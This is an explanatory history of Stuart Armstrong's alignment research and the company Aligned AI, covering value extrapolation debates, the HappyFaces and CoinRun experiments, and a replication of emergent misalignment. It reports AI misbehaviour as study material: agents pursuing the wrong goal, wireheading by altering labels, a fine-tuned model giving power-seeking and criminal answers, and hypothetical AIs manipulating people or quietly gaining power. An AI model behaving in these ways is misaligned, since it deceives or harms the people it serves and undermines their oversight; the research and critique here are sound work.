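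A category theorist reached a similar conclusion a year later in *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, a project for a course on AI safety. The reviewer thought the models were well chosen, because they record what a theory predicts without requiring any particular way of writing it down. But nobody had identified the right morphisms. A relation only shows whether two environments are compatible, while the connections between features are probabilistic. The reviewer suggested replacing the relation with a probability distribution over the features of both models, which would remove the ambiguity in the weather example. There was little to apply category theory to until someone found the right morphisms, which might let mathematicians prove that some ways of updating a model are safe and that others are bound to fail. The reviewer reported that Armstrong used the category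 as a convenient mental tool and was still unconvinced that it would help with splintering.

Armstrong was no more confident in the AXRP interview that September. He thought the formalism might be too general, since he could easily use it to construct toy examples in which extending a concept succeeds and others in which it fails. He had built it so that any change of model, however strange, could be described in one mathematical language. He didn't know whether it was useful for anything except thinking, and he expected experiments to settle the question.

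## 2021 and 2022: Aligned AI and the reasons given for it

On 17 February 2022 Armstrong announced on the Alignment Forum that he was starting a company, Aligned AI, with Rebecca Gorman, whose ideas he had credited in earlier posts. He left his job as a senior researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. According to its entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Aligned AI is a benefit corporation that aims to reduce existential risk through value extrapolation. Value extrapolation means extending a goal or value across a splintering so that it still makes sense in the new model of the world.

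Armstrong claimed that value extrapolation was necessary for alignment and almost sufficient, because it would let an AI draw correct conclusions from human data that define a goal imperfectly. He listed earlier approaches to alignment as partial failures and argued that value extrapolation would make them workable.

One approach he and Gorman discussed the following month was attainable utility preservation, developed by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It penalises an AI for changing how well it could pursue other goals, on the theory that an AI that keeps those abilities steady is not gaining power or causing large side effects. This works in typical situations, but in stranger ones an AI might keep its measured abilities steady and still gain power. An AI that could correctly extend the concept of "power" to these situations would know what the measurement was supposed to track.

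In the AXRP interview that September, Armstrong told Filan that he saw concept extrapolation as "the very center" of preventing disaster from AI. He argued that an AI becomes more capable partly by improving its model of the world, and that if its goals keep the definitions they had in the old model, things will go badly wrong, so the goals have to change with the model. He connected this to a recent argument by the alignment researcher Nate Soares that AI systems' capabilities will at some point generalise much more easily than their goals.

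### Does a safe AI need to know human values?

Armstrong had argued for the "necessary" half of his claim in late 2021. Some researchers hoped to make a powerful AI safe at any task first and add human values later. Yudkowsky had suggested testing such an AI by having it put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without doing anything terrible. Armstrong thought no AI could pass without knowing a good deal about human values because, as he had argued in 2019, one effect is larger than another only in terms of human concerns. For example, the AI's work might slightly unbalance the Earth, which would alter the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing everyone would be a trivial effect by comparison if measured by the mass displaced, but nobody would want the AI to kill people to correct the orbits.

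Rohin Shah agreed that a safe AI would contain some information about human values, but thought this was a weak conclusion because the language model GPT-3 already contained a great deal of it, possibly more than he did. He wanted an AI to act like a well-motivated assistant, explaining the options and asking what the person wants. If the person's answer depended on how the AI phrased the question, the AI could ask how they wanted to be asked. Shah expected most disasters caused by a gap in an AI's knowledge of values to be unlikely, avoidable by asking, or not very important.

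Another participant offered harder cases. In one, a friend sends you a new moral argument, and your AI can't tell whether a hostile AI has manipulated the friend into sending it. Showing you the message may expose you to manipulation, but blocking such messages cuts you off from moral discussion with other people. Shah took this seriously but thought it was mostly a different type of failure, since the AI could know what you wanted and still not know how to protect you.

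Armstrong replied to Shah in *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* (2021). He argued that asking humans questions is safe only if the AI is already well motivated, which takes more knowledge of human values than people assume. An AI must know what people care about to ask at the right moments without steering the answers. For example, "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is usually a pointless question for a robot to ask, but it matters a lot if a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall.

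He also considered a proposal by the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes that an AI should act only in ways that typical people would judge to be good, with typical consequences, and otherwise do nothing. Armstrong objected that an AI could make an ordinary-looking video to persuade someone of something reasonable, and choose a colour scheme that happened to hypnotise that viewer. According to a reply, in one version of the proposal the AI learns to get good grades from human judges, and it might well make such a video. In the other version, the AI has learned the concept of being helpful and following norms, and checks its whole plan against that concept. This AI would notice the hypnosis because it understands its own plan. This seems a good answer to the video example, but it relies on the AI's concept of "helpful" still working in unfamiliar situations, and Armstrong's original concern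 was that it might not.

A commenter objected that a human, Alice, could help Bob, or even an alien, without knowing their extrapolated preferences. Armstrong doubted that she could help a sufficiently strange alien, because she would read human assumptions into its behaviour. The commenter replied that Alice would start by learning how the alien thinks and be very cautious until she had. Armstrong and Mindermann's 2017 theorem shows that she could not learn this from behaviour alone, but it does not show how many assumptions she would have to add.

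By the end of his reply, Armstrong was close to Shah's position on one point. He agreed that an AI could be aligned without knowing all of human values, as long as it had enough structural assumptions to work out the rest when needed. He had discussed these assumptions about what counts as a preference in August 2020. This helps explain the word "almost" in his claim. Value extrapolation would have to start from some basic information about human values, and someone would still have to supply the assumptions that let an AI recognise that information.

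### What had changed?

The first comment on the announcement asked what had changed and what had made Armstrong think the problem was solvable. Another reader, who knew his work well, had downvoted the post for not explaining this. That reader would have been happy to support someone with good ideas and a plan to build a business on them, but Armstrong seemed to be announcing that he now knew how to build aligned AI, using an approach that people had disagreed about for years.

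Armstrong's first reason was that value extrapolation felt central to alignment in a way that other approaches had not, so he thought any progress on it would be progress on alignment in general, and finding one error would not make all the work useless. His second was that he and Gorman had generated some key concepts, which suggested that the problem was ready for further progress.

Later that spring, he explained why he thought partial solutions would be useful. Suppose that under one set of moral principles, a good thing for two beings is worth twice as much as for one, and under another, a human's happiness is worth ten times a dog's. Each set settles some questions by itself. Combining them also shows that the happiness of two humans, worth 20 times a dog's, is preferable to 19 times as much happiness for a dog. An incomplete method of extending concepts could contribute in the same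 way, even if it failed elsewhere.

This is a reason to expect the research to be useful, but a much weaker reason to expect a safe AI, because an AI that extends nearly all its concepts well could still cause a disaster by extending one badly. Armstrong also did not identify any recent discovery in his answer. He had published the main definitions in August 2020 and was reporting greater confidence in the same idea.

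Another commenter guessed that the company would train several models on the same data and treat disagreement between them as a sign that a new case was unlike the training data, then perhaps ask a person. The commenter thought this was promising but worried that the company would concentrate on immediate products and neglect problems specific to very advanced AI. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong described the emphasis on asking people as a common misunderstanding. He told Filan that asking people was a stopgap for current systems and would not ultimately work. He thought getting the right extrapolation onto the list of candidates was harder than choosing it from the list. Most machine-learning methods produce only one candidate, so an AI whose candidates included both making people happy and making videos of happy people would already have solved most of the problem.

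One reader asked which AIs the company could align now and at what price, and whether these included a language model with 20 billion parameters. Armstrong told the reader to contact Gorman on LinkedIn.

### Was this coherent extrapolated volition again?

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, at least where those wishes agreed. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. A commenter thought Armstrong was proposing the same thing under a similar name and asked what progress there had been over the previous decade.

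Armstrong replied that Yudkowsky's method extrapolates a person by defining an idealised version of them and taking that version's values as the answer. He had long criticised this because idealising people could draw them towards terrible values, although he thought Yudkowsky's more recent version of the method was less vulnerable. Armstrong's own method extends features and concepts from one model of the world to another, and could begin without any information about human psychology, or even the information that humans exist.

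He added that coherent extrapolated volition needs someone to solve symbol grounding, whereas value extrapolation partly solves it. In the AXRP interview, he gave the example of an AI trained on videos of happy and sad people. The goal that fits the training data best is always to produce more videos like the happy ones. But an AI with a good model of the world would also know that real people's reactions and hormones correspond to the two groups of videos. This would make real happiness fairly easy to find as a goal, much easier than a goal connecting the videos to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. Armstrong called this a strong belief that he had not proved.

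If he was right, the steps of the 2019 agenda were in an awkward order, because everything else depended on first grounding the symbols in a person's brain. With value extrapolation, researchers could start from rough examples and use the AI's knowledge of the world to infer what the examples referred to.

The commenter accepted that the similar names had caused the confusion, but another reader looked up Yudkowsky's paper and still thought the two ideas were basically the same. The methods do differ, but both have to produce an answer when people have no settled preference.

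### How would anyone know that it worked?

A third critic asked how Armstrong would recognise a solution. They suggested he might mean a way of training an AI so that its actions have good results by human standards, but this is just what people usually mean by an aligned AI. Armstrong replied that the evidence would come from understanding the inside of the algorithm and proving theorems about it, and that behaviour alone would not be enough. The critic asked what the inside should look like. After getting no answer, they wrote again that the lack of criteria made them less excited about the project than about other theoretical work on alignment.

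Armstrong then compared the problem to the moon landing. In 1968 NASA could not prove that a landing would succeed, but it had solved many of the parts, such as reaching the moon and reconnecting the modules. Engineers could also challenge the plan by asking what would happen if the lunar surface was not what they expected. For value extrapolation, he wanted to see an AI do well in every situation that researchers could test completely, such as running a school according to a list of human moral principles, and on the testable parts of more complicated situations. Researchers would also need a better theory, including models of extreme situations and strong arguments that the models were right. Finally, they would try to break the method and check whether the inside of the AI matched their expectations.

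The critic found most of the list familiar, since alignment researchers were already aiming for good behaviour under testing and for tools to inspect AI systems. The critic thought the theory would be new but doubted that anyone could develop it, because predicting how an AI will extend values seemed about as hard as understanding how machines generalise at all. Armstrong agreed that the list was "not very novel" in substance and said alignment needed much more rigour, and quickly.

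The moon-landing comparison makes Armstrong's project look better founded than it was. NASA's engineers knew what a successful landing was and had well-tested laws of physics to predict it. Armstrong had no agreed description of a successful extrapolation of values in a very strange world, and no established theory that covered one. He had also offered people's skill at extending their values as encouragement. Another commenter objected that people do this while surrounded by others of similar power, who reward cooperation and usually stop anyone who goes badly wrong, and that we know little about how well people would do it without those constraints. Armstrong replied that he did not put much weight on the human example, except as something to investigate.

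Other readers asked whose values the AI would extend. Armstrong wanted a method that was acceptable to one given person and would then generalise, much as the agenda had started with one person, H. A commenter warned that several impossibility results apply to combining people's values. Armstrong thought it was feasible in practice to put everyone's utilities on a reasonable scale and add them up. More importantly, he argued that some uses of value extrapolation did not require a complete set of human values or a way to combine them. To build an AI with low impact or little power, for example, designers would instead need to extend the concepts of "impact" and "power". The commenter suspected that a single person's extrapolated values would have many of the same conflicts as a group's, and Armstrong encouraged them to write up the argument.

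### Why start a company?

The founders wanted every AI developer to be using alignment methods before anyone built human-level general AI. They planned to start by selling alignment for more limited systems. They expected businesses to pay for an algorithm that doesn't misbehave as soon as it encounters something new, and becomes cautious and asks for guidance when its instructions are ambiguous.

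The founders explained this further in a public question session, *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, from 1 to 4 March 2022. Armstrong repeated their belief that both creating and distributing solutions were critical. Gorman recalled asking him, while they were doing research together, how alignment methods would get into the AIs that people were building. He would answer that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI would build them in. She would ask, "But what about everybody else?", and Aligned AI was their answer. She also hoped to recruit talented people who would otherwise take well-paid jobs to donate their earnings.

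A questioner asked whether anyone would buy the product if governments did not require it. Gorman compared it to the software that engineers use to design bridges. Engineers would want that software even without regulation because they want their bridges to stay up, and AI companies similarly want to avoid legal settlements and bad publicity. The company would start with the equivalent of engineering principles and build the software later. A commenter on the announcement had suggested selling alignment in a package that also covered bias and privacy, since companies already paid for help with those, and the founders liked the idea.

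Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, gave a different argument for a company. He now called the goal value generalisation, and he expected that achieving it would make AIs more capable, because a method for extending values would also help an AI extend factual concepts. He reasoned that a research institute's main advantage is openness, which it would lose if the results were too dangerous to publish. A company could keep them secret, license them to an organisation it trusted or use them itself.

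He acknowledged the plan's weakness, which is that investors and staff will want to profit from a dangerous idea. He proposed that an independent ethics board should own the company's intellectual property and be able to block its use, but admitted that this solved the problem only formally. The board has no real power if employees can easily leave and continue the work at a partner organisation, which he took to be the lesson of OpenAI's experience. He therefore suggested letting the board order the company to make money instead from safer ideas it had discarded earlier. If the whole approach failed, he would share the failed attempts and partial successes with others.

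In 2022 the founders gave different reasons for forming a company, saying it would help them reach more developers and hire good people. They also said they would sell a project's results only if they could do so without giving a particular boost to AI capabilities.

### What Armstrong said about his earlier work

In the March question session, someone asked whether the company still aimed to align AI with the overlapping and sometimes conflicting mental models that produce people's preferences. This was a fair summary of the first half of the 2019 agenda. Armstrong replied that he saw value extrapolation as "including almost all my previous ideas", and that good value extrapolation would make it much easier to use fragments of people's models in an AI's values. So he presented the earlier work as a part of the new project that would have to come later.

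He also said that the company had already changed the aim of AI safety from aligning an AI with idealised human values to having an AI construct reasonable extensions of human values. This is a smaller change from his own agenda than it sounds, since he had meant to construct U_H too. The difference is that an AI would now do much more of the construction, as new situations arose.

His clearest reference to the agenda came in the September interview, when Filan asked how an AI would rule out sudden reversals like the one in his Bitcoin example. Armstrong answered that "this goes back to my research agenda", since people's preferences do not behave like that. One way he saw to build this into the extrapolation was to include people's meta-preferences about how their preferences should develop, which are incompatible with sudden reversals. Most people would say no if asked whether they would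 like to start wanting the opposite of what they want now because a blockchain had grown.

Alternatively, programmers could write the restriction in by hand. Armstrong compared this to a filter that treats list articles as likely clickbait. The rule looks technical, but it depends on its author's judgement about what is bad for readers. He hoped to do something similar for wireheading and gave a 40% chance that a formula could define it well enough without much reference to values. If he found such a formula, he would add it to the definition of value extrapolation, because people do not want wireheading.

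When Filan asked how to turn this into a program, Armstrong suggested scoring each possible extrapolation on several criteria, including simplicity and how well it fits people's estimated meta-preferences, and choosing the one with the lowest total "energy". He had used the same term in 2019 for his rule for combining partial preferences.

However, meta-preferences, which in 2019 had mainly changed the weights of other preferences, in 2022 limited how a preference could extend into a new situation. Armstrong told Filan that an AI might extend ordinary preferences first and then fit them to the person's meta-preferences, or begin with the meta-preferences, and that only experience would show which worked better.

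### Reasons he did not give

Armstrong's stated reasons were all for working on value extrapolation. He did not say that the 2019 agenda had failed or that he was leaving it. The closest he came was to remark that with other approaches, one error could make all the work useless. The agenda seems to carry that risk, though in 2019 he was confident that some of its ideas would be useful even if the whole procedure did not work.

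Oxford began a freeze on the Future of Humanity Institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, the year Armstrong turned to model splintering. The freeze might explain why he left in 2022, since a company could hire people when the institute could not, although neither founder gave it as a reason. It does not explain his change of subject, because he worked on splintering at the institute for well over a year before leaving.

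The rise of language models is another possible influence. Armstrong published posts about GPT-3 in the spring of 2022, and by 2026 he recalled having thought that its successor, GPT-3.5, was on the verge of general intelligence. He had founded the company before he wrote those posts or formed that view. In the March question session, the founders called fast progress in AI a danger because a superintelligent system might arrive before their work was ready. That danger was as much a reason to hurry with the agenda as with value extrapolation.

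Armstrong told Filan that the company began with image classification because it seemed the easiest place to start and had some potential commercial uses. He also felt that the theory had developed far enough to need practical experience. The company made this choice long after August 2020, so commercial need can't be why he first turned to splintering.

A better explanation for that change may be that Armstrong was tired of specifying everything by hand. In April 2021 he had called his original way of combining preferences messy and ad hoc. In March 2022, a questioner pointed out that neuroscientists can separate liking something from wanting it, and that experiments on mice show either one without the other. The questioner added that alignment research had no way to incorporate such findings. Armstrong, who in 2019 had planned to work by hand, hoped that an AI could learn these subtleties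 from observation or from published papers, "without having to put it all in by hand ourselves".

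## 2022 to 2026: what concept extrapolation and Aligned AI produced

Aligned AI's first published experiments used pictures of faces. In 2022 the company released HappyFaces, a benchmark, or standard test, for image classifiers. Every picture shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled training pictures, smiling faces always have "HAPPY" on them and unsmiling faces always have "SAD". A classifier could therefore fit the labels perfectly by using either the word or the expression. Ordinary training would probably produce one that uses the word, because the text is more prominent.

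The system also gets a second set of pictures without labels, some of which mix the two features, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". It has to detect that its training labels could fit two interpretations, and produce a classifier for each. A person can then choose between the classifiers by labelling one mixed picture. Either could be the intended one, since the designers might have wanted a machine that reads text.

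Armstrong told Filan in the AXRP interview that he thought of this as a toy version of wireheading. An AI rewarded for "happy" pictures could learn to change the writing and leave the face miserable.

Aligned AI tested both classifiers on all four combinations of face and word in equal numbers, and averaged their scores. A system that learned only to read, and used that rule for both classifiers, would get all the words and half the expressions right, for an average of 75%, so only scores above that are much evidence that a system learned both features. The task gets harder as the "mix rate", the share of unlabelled pictures in which the face and the word disagree, gets lower, because the system sees less evidence that the two can differ.

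The existing method to improve on was DivDis, from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022). It trains one network with several outputs, each of which must fit the labelled data, and penalises them when their answers on the unlabelled data carry information about each other. This works best when the two features are unrelated in the unlabelled pictures, at a mix rate of around 50%. At 10%, the correct pair of classifiers agrees on nine pictures out of ten, so DivDis penalises it. If smiles and frowns are equally common, and so are the two kinds of mixed picture, each classifier's answer carries about 0.53 bits of information about the other's, out of a possible 1.

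Aligned AI compared DivDis with two versions of its own method, one of them tuned for low mix rates. The best result was 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%, and the best average over mix rates from 0 to 30% was 90.3%. Outsiders could try to beat these scores, but the company had not yet published the method behind them.

One commenter thought the benchmark was really about sorting unlabelled data into groups. A program could sort the pictures into four clusters, use the labelled pictures to recognise two of them, and build the two classifiers by assigning the remaining clusters one way and then the other. The commenter did not expect this method to win, because the sorting step ignores some of the information in the labels. The method also works only if the user knows in advance that two features matter, and HappyFaces provides that information.

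### Two digits, hundreds of features

Armstrong accepted that counting two features was a human judgement. He gave Filan an even simpler example with handwritten digits. Each training picture has either a zero above another zero, labelled "zero", or a one above another one, labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the upper left curve of the top zero, or any other piece of either digit, would also distinguish the pictures, so hundreds of rules fit the labels.

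The unlabelled pictures determine which of these rules are worth considering. If many pictures show a zero above a one, or a one above a zero, then top and bottom are the useful features. If they show digits with the left half of a zero and the right half of a one, the system should look at halves instead. Armstrong said that he and his colleagues had learned this from the experiments. It fills a gap in his 2020 theory, where he relied on "natural" ways of extending a goal without saying precisely what made them natural.

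Other researchers found the same dependence on the mix of unlabelled data. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023), DivDis recovered both the misleading rule and the true one when the unlabelled data was balanced, but missed the true one when the two features were inversely correlated. Results on real images, which paired handwritten digits with pictures of objects or clothes, also depended heavily on the mix.

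This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to extend human values. The beings Armstrong imagined in 2020, who have only some of the usual ingredients of happiness, do not exist yet, so no dataset contains them. An AI would have to generate examples of them from its own model of the world, and Armstrong hoped for a method that could work from a single predicted case. HappyFaces tested something easier, because even at a mix rate of 10% the system had plenty of real examples to learn from.

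### CoinRun

The company's best-known result came from CoinRun, a video game that OpenAI researchers created in 2018 to test how well AI agents cope with new levels. The agent starts on the left and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it to random places. The agents still ran and jumped competently, but they often went past the coin to the end of the level, because they had learned to go right rather than to get the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

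In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues tried to correct this with ACE, the "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation". They first trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always on the right. Their simple baseline moved or jumped right at random.

The ACE agent began with the same kind of training levels. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, moving mainly right and receiving no reward, and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

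One version of the agent, "prudent ACE", maximised the average of the two candidate reward functions. For the other version, a person compared an image that scored highly on the first candidate with one that scored highly on the second, and picked the image that showed the intended goal. The agent then trained for 100,000 time steps with the chosen function as its reward.

| Agent | Information from the new levels | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above baseline |
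|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard | None | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE | Unlabelled images | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE | Unlabelled images and one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The baseline's score is high because an agent that keeps going right will often bump into the coin. The standard agent did only slightly better, probably because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level it passed the coin and jumped up and down against the right-hand wall until time ran out, whereas the ACE agent turned back. In another, monsters stood beyond the coin. The standard agent stayed on the left, but the ACE agent went straight to the coin, which ended the danger.

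The standard agent and the ACE agent each faced 50,000 test levels, so the gap between their scores is not due to which levels came up. Together with the examples of the agent turning back, the gap is good evidence that ACE changed what the agent was aiming for. But Armstrong and colleagues gave only one score for each agent, and did not show how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training. They also did not report how well an agent does if it earns real rewards for coins in random places. The ACE agent failed in 28% of levels, and without that figure nobody can tell how many of those failures came from a wrong goal and how many from monsters and lava.

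The comparison also favoured ACE, because the standard agent never saw the new levels before its test. DivDis would have been a fairer baseline, since it can also use unlabelled images. Armstrong and his colleagues knew of no earlier work applying such methods to agents that learn from rewards, so they would have had to build that baseline themselves.

### The publicity and the missing replication

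Aligned AI announced in a press release, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, that ACE could work out that it should go for the coin "even without new reward information – just as a human would". Gorman called the result "a seismic shift for countless industries" and spoke of self-driving cars navigating streets they had never seen.

The ACE agent received no reward from the game, but its score of 71.70% relied on a person telling it which reward function was correct. The fairer figure for an agent working alone is 65.42%. Kahn (2023) reported the higher figure in the Fortune article *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough* without mentioning that a person chose the reward function, and described ACE as testing its hypotheses against the new data until one fitted. In the published experiment, the new data could not have shown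 which goal was correct, because both fitted everything the agent had seen. Armstrong wrote that the company also had methods for choosing a reward function without human feedback, but left them for a later post.

Kahn added that the achievement would matter if it held up "in real-world testing". Armstrong told him that the company had already made good progress with 25 examples, and that it wanted ACE to find the right goal the first time it met something unfamiliar. For example, a self-driving car that has seen pedestrians only on crossings cannot collect 50 examples of people crossing elsewhere before it brakes.

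Other researchers have reproduced the original failure, but no independent team appears to have reproduced ACE's success. Reproducing the success would have been difficult in 2023, because the paper called ACE proprietary and did not explain how the algorithm arrived at its two candidates. The company promised that ACE and some demonstrations would soon be available for testing.

A much simpler remedy for CoinRun is to vary the coin's position during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used a maze in which a piece of cheese is usually in the corner. Methods that select training levels for the agent could pick out the rare levels with the cheese elsewhere and use them more often, which in some cases prevented the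 agent from learning to go to the corner. Both remedies need rewarded examples in which the two goals call for different behaviour, whereas ACE needs only unrewarded ones, which is an advantage when designers haven't anticipated the difference.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. They found signs that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, such an agent has no concept of a coin to extend, and asking it to reinterpret its goal would not help. ACE avoids this problem by returning to the training images, where the coin is still visible, much as Armstrong had recommended in 2020.

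A commenter on Armstrong's announcement doubted that dangerous AIs would need this help. The commenter argued that any AI that can do science must be able to notice when two hypotheses fit its evidence and find a way to choose between them, by trying both goals or asking someone. Trying both would not work in CoinRun's test levels, which give no reward for either. Asking would work only if the AI's goal was to do what its designers meant. An AI could understand that they had wanted it to get the coin and still keep going right. Armstrong made this point in 2026, when he distinguished knowing what people would want from having that as a goal.

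### How much of this concerns human values?

In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) argued that AI alignment requires the ability to extend concepts and values safely. Their experiments support the narrower claim that when a label or reward fits two visible features, an algorithm can sometimes find both, even if one is much easier to learn. Armstrong described another test in which smiling faces had a red bar under them and frowning faces had a blue one, and ACE separated expression from colour even though colour was far simpler. He gave no scores for this test, and a reader asked how he could know that the algorithm had picked out smiles.

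Finding more than one candidate extrapolation matters for values too. HappyFaces and CoinRun both test the step Armstrong considered harder, getting the right extrapolation onto the list of candidates. A better version of the same method might help an AI that wrongly treats "make people happy" as "make people smile".

Choosing from the list was easy in these experiments because the overseer already knew what they wanted. In CoinRun, the overseer wanted the agent to get the coin, so one choice between two pictures was enough. But if people have no settled preference about an unfamiliar future, showing them two pictures of it would not reveal a preference and might even create one.

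Prudent ACE comes closer to this problem, since it must act without knowing which goal is right. It did fairly well because an agent can often go for both the coin and the right-hand end in the same level. An agent could not do this with directly opposed goals, such as those in Filan's bank-balance example. An agent can also score well on an average of two goals by doing very well on one and ignoring the other. The CoinRun paper did not test the smooth minimum that Armstrong had suggested in 2020.

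### Later research

The company also promoted its work on more immediate problems, as its founders had planned. Aligned AI reported winning a CogX prize in September 2023 for two projects on gender bias. EquitAI constrains a language model to produce text without gender bias, and faAIr measures and ranks the bias of different models. The company also worked on filtering harmful prompts to chatbots.

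In September 2025, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) gave a public account of ACE. The paper deals with training data in which a misleading feature predicts the label perfectly, as in HappyFaces. It notes that much earlier research assumed the data contained a few labelled exceptions. Without any, the data does not determine the right rule, so the paper proposes learning a set of concepts instead of one. Collaboration with researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Oxford opened the work to more scrutiny, but the paper isn't an independent test, because co-authors Armstrong, Gorman and Maranhão had all worked on the CoinRun paper.

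Earlier in 2025, Armstrong and Gorman had investigated emergent misalignment, a surprising form of generalisation in language models. Other researchers had given it that name after they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also began to give power-seeking, sexist and criminal answers on unrelated subjects. Armstrong and Gorman were excited because, if a single "misalignment" feature caused all this behaviour, researchers could measure and reduce that feature.

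They repeated the training and came to doubt that such a feature existed. When they asked their model what it would do as ruler of the world, it proposed compulsory kindness and a global network of "empathy centers". In *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, they suggested that the training had damaged the controls OpenAI had added to the model, so that it went back to imitating the people whose writing it had learned from.

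If that was right, the retrained model's answers should seem more human. Armstrong and Gorman told the model that they were devout followers of various religions and asked what it thought of God. They also told it to act drunk and say what excited it most. They generated 100 responses from the original GPT-4o and 100 from the retrained model, then had the original GPT-4o estimate how likely it was that a human wrote each one. It rated the retrained model's responses as far more likely to be human. On the religious question, the difference was significant for Christians, Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists, though smaller for Buddhists. It was not significant for Jedi, the control.

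The result fits Armstrong and Gorman's explanation but does not rule out the original one, because a model could become both more human-sounding and more harmful. One of the original researchers objected that they had compared the wrong models. The original study had also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code written for teaching, and these became less coherent without becoming as misaligned. Armstrong and Gorman needed to show that the model trained on ordinary insecure code sounded more human than these models. They agreed that this was worth investigating. They had already acknowledged that their explanation did not account for the model trained on secure code, or for a model that became misaligned after training on sequences of numbers.

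Unlike the work on the game and the pictures, this work was about moral behaviour, but it did not use concept extrapolation. It was a study of how a model's training can go wrong, and it offered no method for extending the model's values correctly.

Armstrong's plan for value generalisation, posted on 31 August 2026, has three parts. The AI must recognise that a situation is new in a way that matters for values, identify the features that should decide what to do, and then reach a good decision that it can criticise and improve. The HappyFaces and CoinRun experiments mostly concern the second part, because the researchers had already arranged for the important difference to appear in the data.

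Armstrong thought language models were good at discussing values once someone had chosen the right concepts, but poor at choosing the concepts. He tested this by adapting the story in which Diogenes answers Plato's definition of a human as a featherless biped by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong told Anthropic's Claude that a listener had grabbed "one of his fellows" by the neck and argued that this fellow, who was small, pale and a bit stupid, was not human. Claude recognised the similarity to the story but still concluded that the fellow was human, without considering that he might be the chicken.

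This is weak evidence of a special human ability, because it was a single prompt that Armstrong admitted was misleading, and he did not report how people answered it. A commenter argued that language models generalise less well than people, but that the gap is smaller than many believe. When another reader asked what the research would involve, Armstrong replied that he would not share all the details. He mentioned results on goal misgeneralisation that he believed no other approach had achieved, and called the early signs promising.

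### What is left of the company?

According to Companies House's *Company Overview for ALIGNED AI LIMITED*, the founders registered the company on 13 December 2021, two months before Armstrong announced it. The UK register listed it as active in the spring of 2024, with an office in Thame, near Oxford. That entry is too old to show whether it was still active in December 2026.

Aligned AI's last publicly recorded funding round raised $730,000 from individual investors and valued the company at $24 million. Kahn reported it in September 2023. At the time, Gorman was chief executive, Armstrong was chief technology officer, and a patent for ACE was pending. According to EnSpire Oxford's undated profile *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*, ACE, EquitAI and a third method, ClassifAI, have led to patents and products. The company's sales and current staff numbers are not public.

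Aligned AI called concept extrapolation its "core technology" in its 2023 press release. Gorman's aim sounds more modest in *Meet Rebecca Gorman* (Lev-Ram, 2023), which describes her as trying to align AI with "what humans are actually asking it to do". The September 2025 paper on ACE still listed Aligned AI as Armstrong and Gorman's affiliation, so the research had not stopped by then.

The company's public messages were shifting to other subjects. In August 2025 it promoted "AI Chaperones" on Bluesky, a system built on a language model to detect and prevent one-sided emotional attachments to chatbots. In November it advertised Gorman's podcast, *Demystifying Technology*, which covered AI companions and the secrecy of technology companies. In its account description, the company still promised that the problem of getting AIs to follow human values "will be solved", but did not mention concept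 extrapolation. Its latest post, on 11 November 2025, was about OpenAI's spending commitments and is the last dated public evidence of the company's own activity.

In his 2026 proposal, Armstrong treated Aligned AI as one source of earlier results. He asked for advice, colleagues and money to set up a research organisation or a commercial venture. He did not say whether Aligned AI was still operating or whether he still worked there.

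## What became of each of the agenda's open problems

Armstrong kept writing about many of the agenda's ideas after 2019, but anyone continuing the project would need results they could check. A finding, whether a success or a failure, counts as written up if it includes a claim that could turn out to be wrong, an account of what someone tried, and an outcome that later readers can find.

Readers can check the 2020 theorem on agents that influence what they learn, but Armstrong's 2026 plan for value generalisation includes a result they can't check from the text. In a footnote, he writes that ACE, Aligned AI's algorithm, separated "darkness" from "tankiness" in a recreation of an old machine-learning problem. In the original story, a classifier seemed to recognise tanks but had learned to recognise cloudy days, because someone had photographed all the tanks in bad weather. Armstrong's claim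 may well be true, but the footnote gives no score and does not describe the test.

By this standard, three of the agenda's ten open problems have partial answers. Three more became part of Armstrong's later work, and a search found no write-up of the other four.

| Open problem | What became of it | Furthest point reached in public |
|---|---|---|
| Defining partial preferences | Partly answered | A formal definition, last revised in April 2021, that nobody has applied to a real person |
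| Grounding mental symbols | Carried over | A 2022 argument that value extrapolation would partly solve it |
| Asking questions without manipulating | Partly answered, the rest carried over | Conditions under which an AI has no incentive to influence what it learns |
| Generalising preferences | Carried over | Experiments with pictures and a video game |
| Setting weights | Partly answered | A rule worked through for an imaginary robot |
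| Identity and moral growth | No write-up found | A 2021 sketch in which people have preferences about who they become |
| Self-referential meta-preferences | No write-up found | The 2019 description of the problem |
| People rejecting an imposed utility function | No write-up found | Suggestions for involving people in the construction |
| Errors from maximising an approximation | Carried over | A 2026 argument that these are failures to generalise |
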